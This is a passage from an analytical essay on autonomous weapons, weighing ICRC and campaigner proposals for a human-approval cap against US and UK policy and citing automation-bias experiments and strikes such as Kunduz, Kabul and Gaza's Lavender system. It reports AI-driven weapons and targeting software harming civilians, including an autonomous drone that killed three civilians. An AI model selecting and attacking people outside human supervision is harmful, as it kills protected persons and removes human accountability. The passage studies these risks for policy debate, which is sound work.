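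The ICRC is especially concerned about machine learning that continues after activation. Suppose a drone's software adjusts itself during a mission and begins to treat anyone with a long object near a road as a fighter. The drone's target profile is now different from the one that the commander assessed and that lawyers reviewed before the army adopted the weapon. The ICRC says that states must repeat the legal review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, but they can hardly do so while the drone is in the air. An operator would not solve the problem, because she might reject some bad proposals but would not know that the rule behind them had changed. Sari, who disagrees with the ICRC on much else, also sees a difficulty, since a weapon that adjusts its own target profile or threshold of certainty comes close to deciding for itself what counts as a lawful target.

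The argument is weaker for a model that finished learning before the mission. The ICRC names weapons with machine learning as likely examples of unpredictability, but does not always separate models that keep learning during the mission from those that do not. If the model no longer changes, engineers can measure how often it errs, much as gunners know how widely their shells scatter. But the measured error rate holds only in conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try to change them with decoys and false signals. This is a reason to limit where an army may use the weapon, and perhaps to test it more, but it does not show that every such weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

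### Two bans and a set of limits

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2020), a report by SIPRI and the ICRC, lists supervision as one of three kinds of control, along with limits on the weapon itself and on the environment where people use it. The treaty the ICRC wants would contain all three.

It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to target humans directly.

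For all other autonomous weapons, it would restrict targets, surroundings, area, running time and number of strikes, as described above. It would also require, as far as feasible, that a human can supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where such supervision is not feasible, it would require a mechanism that automatically destroys or disables the weapon.

So supervision is not quite a minimum in the ICRC's scheme. A weapon that attacks radars could operate unsupervised if its users could not keep in contact with it, provided that it met the other limits and then disabled itself. The sample cap has no such fallback. It would require approval if users could foresee that a strike might kill a bystander, however reliably the weapon disabled itself afterwards. The fallback has a precedent from 1907, when states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless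 once their users lost control of them.

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC supports the group's draft text as a basis for treaty negotiations but regrets that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people and no longer included a clause restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. To show why the clause matters, the ICRC describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to its ordinary route. A weapon activated while the soldiers were aboard could strike after civilian passengers had replaced them.

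The campaigning organisations ask for a similar treaty. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a protocol that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The statement does not list which weapons belong in each group. The three organisations warn of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias, and of armies using these systems routinely before any rules exist.

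The ICRC shares that concern about timing. It considers the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995 among the most successful, because states agreed on them before armies had used the weapons in the field. States restricted landmines in 1980 and added requirements for fencing, monitoring and a limited working life in 1996. Most states then decided that these measures were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those in 1997. The ICRC says some military powers still keep such mines because they will not give them up before their potential adversaries do.

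These precedents support acting early, but they don't fit autonomous weapons perfectly. A mine can lie in a field long after a war, while a drone runs out of power within hours and may carry a camera. It may also soon be too late to act before these weapons are in use, since the campaigners themselves cite growing reports that armies are already testing and deploying them. The chance of acting in time is probably better for weapons that target people, because the ICRC says armies have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against objects.

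### Why supervision is not enough when people are the target

The ICRC would accept autonomous attacks on objects, with limits and a supervisor, but not on people, because a person's legal protection often depends on intentions and circumstances that a target profile can't capture. It gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A sensor would record the same theft whatever his motive, but he remains protected if he wants to sell the weapons for himself. If he is helping the enemy, attackers may target him while he does it.

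Clearing the area of civilians does not solve this, because any soldier may become a protected person by surrendering or collapsing from his wounds. Some states read a white flag as surrender, and others as a request to talk. An on-the-loop operator would have to notice the change and stop the attack within seconds, perhaps while several other drones were closing in on other people.

This problem is worse when many weapons are used at once. The law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness could breach this rule, because its users could expect it to keep striking soldiers who were already out of the fight. One operator could not realistically stop each of those strikes.

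The August paper adds that such weapons would spread. Police forces might acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might capture or modify them. A supervision rule protects people only while the weapon's holder follows it, and a new owner may switch the supervision off. If no army buys weapons that hunt people, fewer will exist to steal or copy. Some critics also make a separate moral argument against letting any machine choose a person to kill, even one that never makes a mistake.

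The ICRC's proposed clause would ban autonomous weapons that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. It would ban a drone that attacks a man carrying a pipe unless an operator stops it, even if the operator is attentive. A weapon aimed at tanks could remain legal despite the crews inside. A drone that waits for a person to approve each attack could also remain legal, because it does not count as autonomous. If software marks the man as a fighter and an officer approves the strike after a two-second glance, the ban does not protect him.

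## The case against a fixed cap

Opponents of a cap can also cite the two-second glance. They argue that if human approval can mean so little, a treaty should not make it the test of a lawful attack, especially when the people who designed, tested and deployed the weapon had months to think. They object to a rule that fixes in advance how close to each strike a human has to make the decision, though few of them want to make machines responsible for killing.

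### Judgement before activation

By the time a drone reaches a village, many people have already made decisions about it. Engineers chose the features in its target profile, testers measured how often it mistakes a pipe for a rocket launcher, and lawyers reviewed the weapon. A headquarters wrote the rules of engagement, which tell a force when it may open fire, and an officer decided to send the drone there. Any of these people could have protected a man carrying a pipe, for instance by ruling out attacks on people on foot within a kilometre of a well or a clinic. They also had far more time than an operator with a video feed and four minutes to decide.

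In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) complains that talk of "the loop" ignores these earlier decisions and encourages officials to add a human at the end of a process as an afterthought. He also finds the term hard to apply. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process in question is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance. The same ambiguity applies to a fighter pilot who tells uncrewed escort aircraft which manoeuvre to carry out.

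The sample cap avoids much of this confusion because it ties approval to a particular action. Under it, a pilot who ordered a manoeuvre did not approve the strike that followed. But DiNapoli's other complaint still holds, since "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. He would replace it with meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires human influence over the use of force to be real and not only formal. He would apply this standard at several stages of a weapon's life.

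### The American standard

The United States bases its policy on earlier judgement. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level is not fixed and can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

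Under this standard, human judgement means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, with care and within the law of war. An officer can meet the standard by sending a weapon to search an area for two hours, even if she never sees what it hits.

The directive's main safeguard is a senior review on top of the ordinary legal one. Before formal development starts, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before forces receive it, the first two must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition. The weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. If machine learning changes how it operates, the weapon must be tested again. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but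 under a law for the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon must tell Congress when that happens.

The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon, not even those that target people, and does not require anyone to approve or watch individual strikes. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, a category that on the usual reading includes software that only recommends targets. The Lieber Institute piece states that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene and override, but this goes further than the directive, which allows for weapons that nobody supervises after activation. People must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. This requirement helps if a drone malfunctions, but not if it attacks a farmer because he fits its target profile, since the drone is then working as designed.

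American policy moved towards more autonomy in 2026. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The 90-day deadline for updating the directive fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced a new four-star command to expand the use of autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to Voice of America's *Глава Пентагону оголосив про створення командування автономної війни, враховуючи досвід України*.

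Relying on earlier judgement is a problem because the people who exercised it did not know about the man on the path. They were deciding about kinds of people, places and objects. Armies know the limits of such decisions, so rules of engagement usually leave the last judgement to a soldier, who must decide whether a particular person is showing hostile intent. With an unsupervised drone, software makes that judgement. This may not matter on the open sea, but in a village, earlier decisions can only make a wrong strike less likely, because the people who made them cannot respond to what the man does next.

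Judgement made before a weapon is used also takes time, and the Pentagon is cutting some of that time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September under which lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The order gives limited cause for alarm, since these weapons are aimed at drones and the rules on using them stay the same. But if the Pentagon extended ten-day reviews to weapons that seek out people, it could no longer claim that careful review makes up for the lack of a human operator.

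### Jamming and speed

An enemy with a good jammer can stop drone attacks by a side that obeys the cap, but not by a side that ignores it. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

A simple sum shows how much this could matter. Suppose that jamming cuts the link on a share *j* of flights before the operator can approve an attack, and that unsupervised drones are unaffected. To carry out the same number of attacks, the side that obeys the cap needs

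1 / (1 − *j*)

times as many drones. If jamming stops 60% of its flights, it needs two and a half times as many, and if jamming stops 90%, it needs ten times as many. A country defending itself against a larger neighbour may not have them.

Speed causes a similar problem even when the link works. POST, the British Parliament's science office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences, which can react faster than an operator. Some American officials expect the same problem elsewhere. DiNapoli quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, on whether a human would be in the loop for every autonomous decision: "I don't think that's possible anymore." In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North America, told senators that the United States had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop to act fast enough.

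Supporters of a cap have a good answer on air defence, since they can exempt it, as the sample cap does. On targeting software, War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, so they should redesign it rather than give it up.

The answer on speed also holds for many attacks on land, where the attacker often chooses the pace. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, an American think tank estimated that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. In a team of ten who did nothing else, each person would have 36 seconds per decision. An attacker targeting a building doesn't have to decide within seconds, as a gunner facing an incoming missile does. According to a Bloomberg investigation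 quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, American forces in the 2026 war with Iran had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and did in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier wars. Commanders may have had military reasons to hurry, but most of those targets would still have been there the following week.

The objection about jamming is harder to answer. Engineers can reduce the problem with terminal guidance, or by guiding a drone through a fibre-optic cable, as both armies in Ukraine do. But a target may appear only after the link is lost, and a cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Supporters of a cap should admit that it would sometimes stop an outnumbered defender from attacking troops who are about to overrun its position, and that some of the defender's soldiers would die as a result.

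Unsupervised weapons can also harm protected persons. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in that war of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Jamming may even cause autonomous weapons to hit the wrong target. Two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake in May, and TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* mentions the possibility that Russian interference had confused their autonomous systems. The Italian technology site is a weak source for this, but the mechanism is plausible. If so, an army that removed its operators in response to jamming would be doing so just when its drones were most likely to go astray.

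### Britain's position

Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, also made the argument about adversaries in late May 2026. He told the Financial Times that Britain needed to be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its opponents would not accept the same limits. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek account of the interview, adds that he meant exceptional cases and saw no conflict with existing policy. Semafor summarised the same story as British officials considering "lifting requirements that humans should always choose targets".

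Carns spoke on the record, so there is little doubt about his own view. The claim that other officials are considering a change comes from the Financial Times, and the other outlets repeat it without confirming it. Semafor's summary also makes the existing rule sound stricter than it is. Britain's 2022 policy, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", but it does not require a human to choose each target. Carns could therefore say he was keeping to the policy, since ministers can decide that very little involvement is appropriate in some contexts.

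His remarks fit less well with Britain's other assurances. The defence ministry says that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. According to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*, Britain also told a UN body that it neither has nor plans to develop autonomous weapons that operate outside human supervision. But a force can take the human out when necessary only if it already owns a weapon that works without one. TecnoAndroid reports that the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February.

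Since then Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, has told Parliament that Britain joined the consensus on preparing a new international instrument, and that weapons that detect, select and engage targets must provide for human involvement. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, which reports his answer, adds that Britain had previously considered existing law sufficient. His answer does not rule out what Carns proposed.

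Much of Britain's investment is meant to help humans decide faster. In January the ministry named 26 companies to develop decision-support software for its Asgard targeting programme. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a larger plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. A human may formally approve every strike these networks propose. That would satisfy the 2022 policy even if she had only a few seconds for each.

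### Machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is clearer. It also does not panic or seek revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army medical service survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

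The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher concluded in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that if an autonomous weapon would cause less civilian harm than the alternatives and achieve the same military result, the legal duty to take precautions could require a commander to use it. A ban would take that choice away. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman similarly argued in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) that critics who compare machines with an ideal soldier forget how often real soldiers make mistakes.

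Two American strikes in Afghanistan show what those mistakes can look like. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. According to the investigation by US Central Command, the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of sites they must not attack, and an equipment failure then stopped the aircraft from sending video or electronic messages. The crew moved further away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them, and the distance made their sensors less accurate. When the target's coordinates led them to an open field, they chose a nearby building that roughly matched the target's description. They sent the building's location to headquarters about a minute before firing, but nobody there recognised it as the hospital.

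On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a drone crew followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was planning another attack. The drone's video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the crew launched a missile. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes).

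A cap on AI would not have prevented the strikes in Kunduz or Kabul, because humans made both decisions. So opponents are right that human approval guarantees little. But panic and revenge explain only part of what happened. The apparent missile mattered at Kunduz, and the fear of another bombing probably mattered in Kabul, but both crews went wrong mainly because they trusted bad information. Software can also rely on bad information. In the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children, the attackers allegedly relied on out-of-date data. According to Cole and Wilkinson, an algorithm had reportedly identified the target, and the humans who reviewed it missed the error.

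Two disasters also cannot show how often humans err. To compare crews with a machine, one would need to know how many strikes they carried out correctly and how many they rightly called off, and then test the machine on similar cases. In 2014 David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants. He now believes the technology has improved enough for AI to weigh whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians will die, provided that humans stay on the loop, according to a Guardian interview relayed in Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*. He has relevant experience, but this is his opinion rather than a test result.

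Even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, a cap could still be justified, because it adds human supervision without banning the machine. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack protected persons in 4% of their strikes, and a drone does so in 2%. Banning the drone would double the error rate. But if an operator must approve each strike the drone proposes and catches a quarter of its mistakes, she reduces the wrong strikes in 200 proposals from four to three. If she can only refuse proposals, she cannot order a wrong strike when the drone has correctly decided not to attack.

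Requiring human approval can sometimes put protected people at greater risk. While a supervisor checks a strike, a family may walk into the danger area or a fighter may surrender. If she wrongly refuses to fire an interceptor, the missile gets through. And if approval takes so long that commanders use artillery instead of a drone, civilians may be worse off than without the cap. The argument from fewer errors is therefore strongest as a warning against a slow or badly designed cap.

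There is also a case for giving machines a veto over humans. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack if it would break rules of war written into the code. At Kunduz, a far simpler program that compared the aim point with a list of hospitals might have stopped the attack. A cap is compatible with such a program, since both the human and the machine would have to agree before a strike. The Queen Mary University of London article, based on research with the military ethicist Neil Renic, raises a different objection to dispassionate weapons, which is that AI targeting can weaken moral restraint among the people who use it. An operator might then become less willing to refuse a strike the longer she worked with the system, which would reduce the benefit of having both checks.

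### What existing law already forbids

Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the law of war never allowed an army to release a weapon into a town if the weapon could not distinguish civilians from combatants. The same weapon might be lawful in a desert or on the high seas. On this view, a cap forbids either what is already illegal or attacks that would harm nobody the law protects. The United States makes the first half of this argument at the Geneva talks, maintaining that existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions. Anderson and Waxman add that autonomy will arrive in small steps, with no clear point at which a treaty could draw a line. They would rather states develop shared standards from existing law as they learn how the weapons behave.

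The existing rules mostly require an attacker to take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm. They do not specify how long a weapon may search or whether anyone must watch it, and states still disagree about whether an attack begins when the attacker switches the weapon on. A commander can sincerely believe that his drone is accurate enough to use in a village and find out afterwards that he was wrong. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general found no violation of the law of war. The Kunduz investigation found that some personnel had broken that law, but not that they had committed a war crime. Most of the strikes that a cap is meant to prevent would be mistakes like these. A ban on attacking civilians does little to prevent them, because the attacker does not know that he is attacking civilians.

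The United States does not rely on the general rules alone either. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review, repeated testing and limits on time and area, because an ordinary legal review would not cover every way an autonomous weapon can fail. If such detailed rules are useful for one army, it is hard to see why the general rules would be enough for everyone else. An American official could answer that the Pentagon can revise a directive quickly as the technology changes, whereas a treaty might preserve a mistake for decades. That is a reasonable concern about a treaty's technical provisions. But if a government can revise its own policy in 90 days, it can also loosen the limits that quickly.

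### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to the idea of control. They think control assumes machines with little autonomy and a human who manages every detail, and that it will suit armies less and less as robots improve. They suggest treating the human as a commander instead.

The case against a fixed cap draws on Australian military doctrine, which separates command from control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions and leads. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out orders. Many Western armies say they practise "mission command", which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander explains the operation's purpose, its limits and the acceptable level of risk, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. For example, an officer might order a group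 of drones to keep enemy vehicles off a bridge until dawn and to avoid the hospital beside it, without approving each attack.

This is a fair description of how officers lead large units, since no general approves every shot. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand what the commander wants. A lieutenant who finds refugees on the bridge knows that the order to stop vehicles does not mean killing them, and the law would forbid it anyway. A drone has only the limits somebody thought to program. Hepworth and colleagues themselves mark several principles of mission command "Yes and No" when they assess whether machines can meet them. Their account also includes monitoring the situation as it develops, which a commander cannot do if she has lost contact with the drones.

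So the proposal is useful for deciding what a human should specify before a mission, but it does not replace supervision during the mission. Before it could, an army would have to show that its drones can handle refugees on a bridge about as well as a lieutenant can.

### Rejecting any cap or only a uniform one

Some of these critics would oppose the sample cap however many exceptions it contained. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It objects to other states fixing the level of supervision in advance, and another exception would not remove that objection. Schmitt and Thurnher, and Anderson and Waxman, are close to this position, since they would leave the choice of supervision to the states that use the weapons, under existing law.

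Others object only to requiring the same supervision for every action. DiNapoli wants real human control but would not define it by whether a person is in the loop. The Lieber Institute piece is sympathetic to American flexibility but concludes that this flexibility needs minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. The War on the Rocks article calls on allied governments to agree now which judgements should remain human. Omand accepts that humans will not approve each attack but still wants them to oversee the system. A cap with different levels for different actions could satisfy most of these critics, although they would disagree about which level each action needs.

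Carns could belong to either group, because he has not said who would decide when a case is exceptional. Britain would still have a cap if a treaty or published policy listed the exceptions beforehand, such as defending a ship against incoming missiles, but not if a commander could remove human supervision whenever he thought it necessary.

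## Whether human supervisors catch a machine's mistakes

Supporters of the limit want a human to approve or stop each action, while most opponents want people to exercise judgement earlier. A third group thinks the rule expects too much of the supervisor. They argue that if a strike requires the supervisor's approval, everyone else will assume that someone has examined it, even if the supervisor had neither the time nor the information to do so.

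In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its language models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, objects that drawing the line there makes human approval look like the main safeguard. The law often requires a judgement about a particular person in particular circumstances, such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting at that moment. Targeting software instead detects features that tend to occur together in its data and gives the operator a target it has already selected. Villar thinks that an operator given only this result cannot make the legal judgement, so the operator's approval gives the strike undeserved legitimacy. Villar does not object to software that displays information and leaves a human to work out who may lawfully be attacked.

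Her argument is strong when the screen shows only the word "fighter". It is weaker if the operator also gets the raw video and has time to watch it, because the operator can then look for the circumstances that the software left out. Researchers can test whether operators would actually look.

These critics disagree about the remedy. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put several safeguards in place, including human control at a speed and scale that people can mentally handle. Others would regulate the software and the organisation around it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an analysis of the war in Ukraine, proposes limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive and checking how often people overrule the system. Perry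 World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly places the main risk in how people and machines work together. Directive 3000.09 does not cover decision-support software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame the limited scrutiny of such software on a flawed presumption about the human's role.

### Why people stop checking

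Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farmer whom the software has marked as a fighter. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the software gave no warning, for example that the building behind the farmer is a clinic.

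Better software can make the problem worse. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This may be because operators of accurate systems rarely see an error. Suppose an operator properly checks 15 proposals an hour, as in the earlier checking-time example, and one proposal in 200 is wrong. She has a 55% chance of seeing no errors in an eight-hour shift. After a few weeks, approving everything will seem reasonable to her, and it will be much faster than checking.

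People may lose skill as well as attention. The Australian Army Research Centre describes what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, the concern that soldiers who leave difficult decisions to software get less practice in making them. An operator would then be less prepared to overrule the machine when she needed to. The argument is theoretical, but anyone who limits AI systems to human supervision should take it seriously, because that limit relies on people who can still do the job without the software.

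People can also show algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to trust it. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, criticizes legal scholars for repeatedly assuming automation bias and overlooking research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The danger to protected persons depends on what the machine advised. Passengers may die if an operator wrongly rejects a warning that their aircraft is civilian, whereas wrongly rejecting a proposal to attack lets a lawful target escape.

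### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

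People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they know more. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

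These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because some people who changed their answer corrected a mistake. Going from the least to the most AI background lowered the rate by only four percentage points, so an army could not expect a general course on AI to make a careless supervisor careful.

In 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

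| | West Point cadets | Comparable members of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as an estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row matters most for a cap because it estimates how often people adopted the machine's mistakes. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's, even after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Military training may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove this. The difference might also arise because the academy selects its students or because the public took the test three years earlier. Even the cadets changed their answers in response to about one in twelve wrong recommendations, although they were not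 under fire and had the evidence on the screen.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. They report 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total of 519 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44%), so the count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it when the AI agreed.

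*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes an experiment that came closer to real targeting. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a targeting system in use and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

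This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to AI. But a participant could be more suspicious of software than of a colleague and still approve most of the software's wrong targets. If the extra information closed the gap by making people more willing to approve the software's targets, it helps when the software is right but does harm when it is wrong. Shereshevsky himself warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

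The third military experiment tested labels like the one on the man with the pipe. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed short videos to 81 Australian officer cadets, who had to decide whether to shoot a person approaching their colleagues. The person might be holding a weapon or something harmless, and the screen showed a correct label, an incorrect label or no label. The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the other 27 saw a darker, blurred version.

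The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group, though with so few participants the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one. The object the person held mattered far more. For a person in military clothing in the clear video, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% if he held a rifle but only 32% if he held an oddly shaped camera. So about two in three cadets would have shot a man with a camera, and a correct label did not reliably stop them. These cadets gained little from correct labels, though incorrect ones did not mislead them much.

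### Two air-defence disasters

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones went wrong, and the army's established practice was to rely on the automated settings. Because the army had taught the crews to trust the machine, a rule that merely required their approval might have changed little.

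Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had made the opposite mistake of trusting a machine too little. On 3 July 1988 they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had recognised the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, dismissed that result and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

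Requiring the human and the machine to agree before firing would have prevented the Vincennes disaster, if the crew could not override the machine. It would have helped with the Patriots only if somebody had checked the aircraft's identity by another method. In both cases the people in charge had little time to decide and believed they were under attack. Supervision of air defence has to cope with those conditions, so it is unlikely to work as well there as in a planned attack on a building.

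### Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military used two AI systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender marked people as suspected members of armed groups, and The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to attack. People decided on the strikes, so neither system was an autonomous weapon.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Lavender had produced tens of thousands of names. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, intelligence officers told the magazine they spent around 20 seconds on each name and in many cases confirmed only that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in a certain proportion of cases. One officer said he added nothing beyond a stamp of approval.

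The Israeli military disputed parts of this account. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, it described the system as a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified. It also said its procedures required an individual assessment of each target's expected military advantage and collateral damage. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE likewise maintains that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, though it lists automation bias among the known difficulties.

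Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target Israeli commanders required before a strike. If officers were approving names after 20 seconds, a minimum checking time might have helped. But if commanders had decided to accept a high risk of error, an officer could have studied each file for an hour and still approved a weak case within the rules.

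Judging by the reported figures, hurried checking would also have been a choice. Critics usually put the number of names at 37,000. Reviewing them all would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at an hour each, which is four weeks' work for about 230 officers. Israel might have found it hard to spare that many trained people in the first weeks of a war, but a large army could have done it if it had prioritized careful review or accepted fewer strikes.

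Later casualty figures cannot show how many people died because Lavender or The Gospel was wrong and the reviewing officer failed to notice. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that, according to Israel's own military data, 83% of the people its forces had killed in Gaza by May 2025 were civilians. This terrible proportion also reflects the weapons Israel used and the number of civilian deaths its commanders accepted for each target. A reviewer who correctly identified a fighter could still approve a strike on a house full of his relatives.

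These reports and the Israeli experiment conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment, individual soldiers judged single strikes without a commander waiting for their answer, while the officers in Gaza worked within an organisation that decided how many names to process and what counted as enough evidence. A soldier sceptical of software may still approve its targets if his superiors expect him to.

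### The school at Minab

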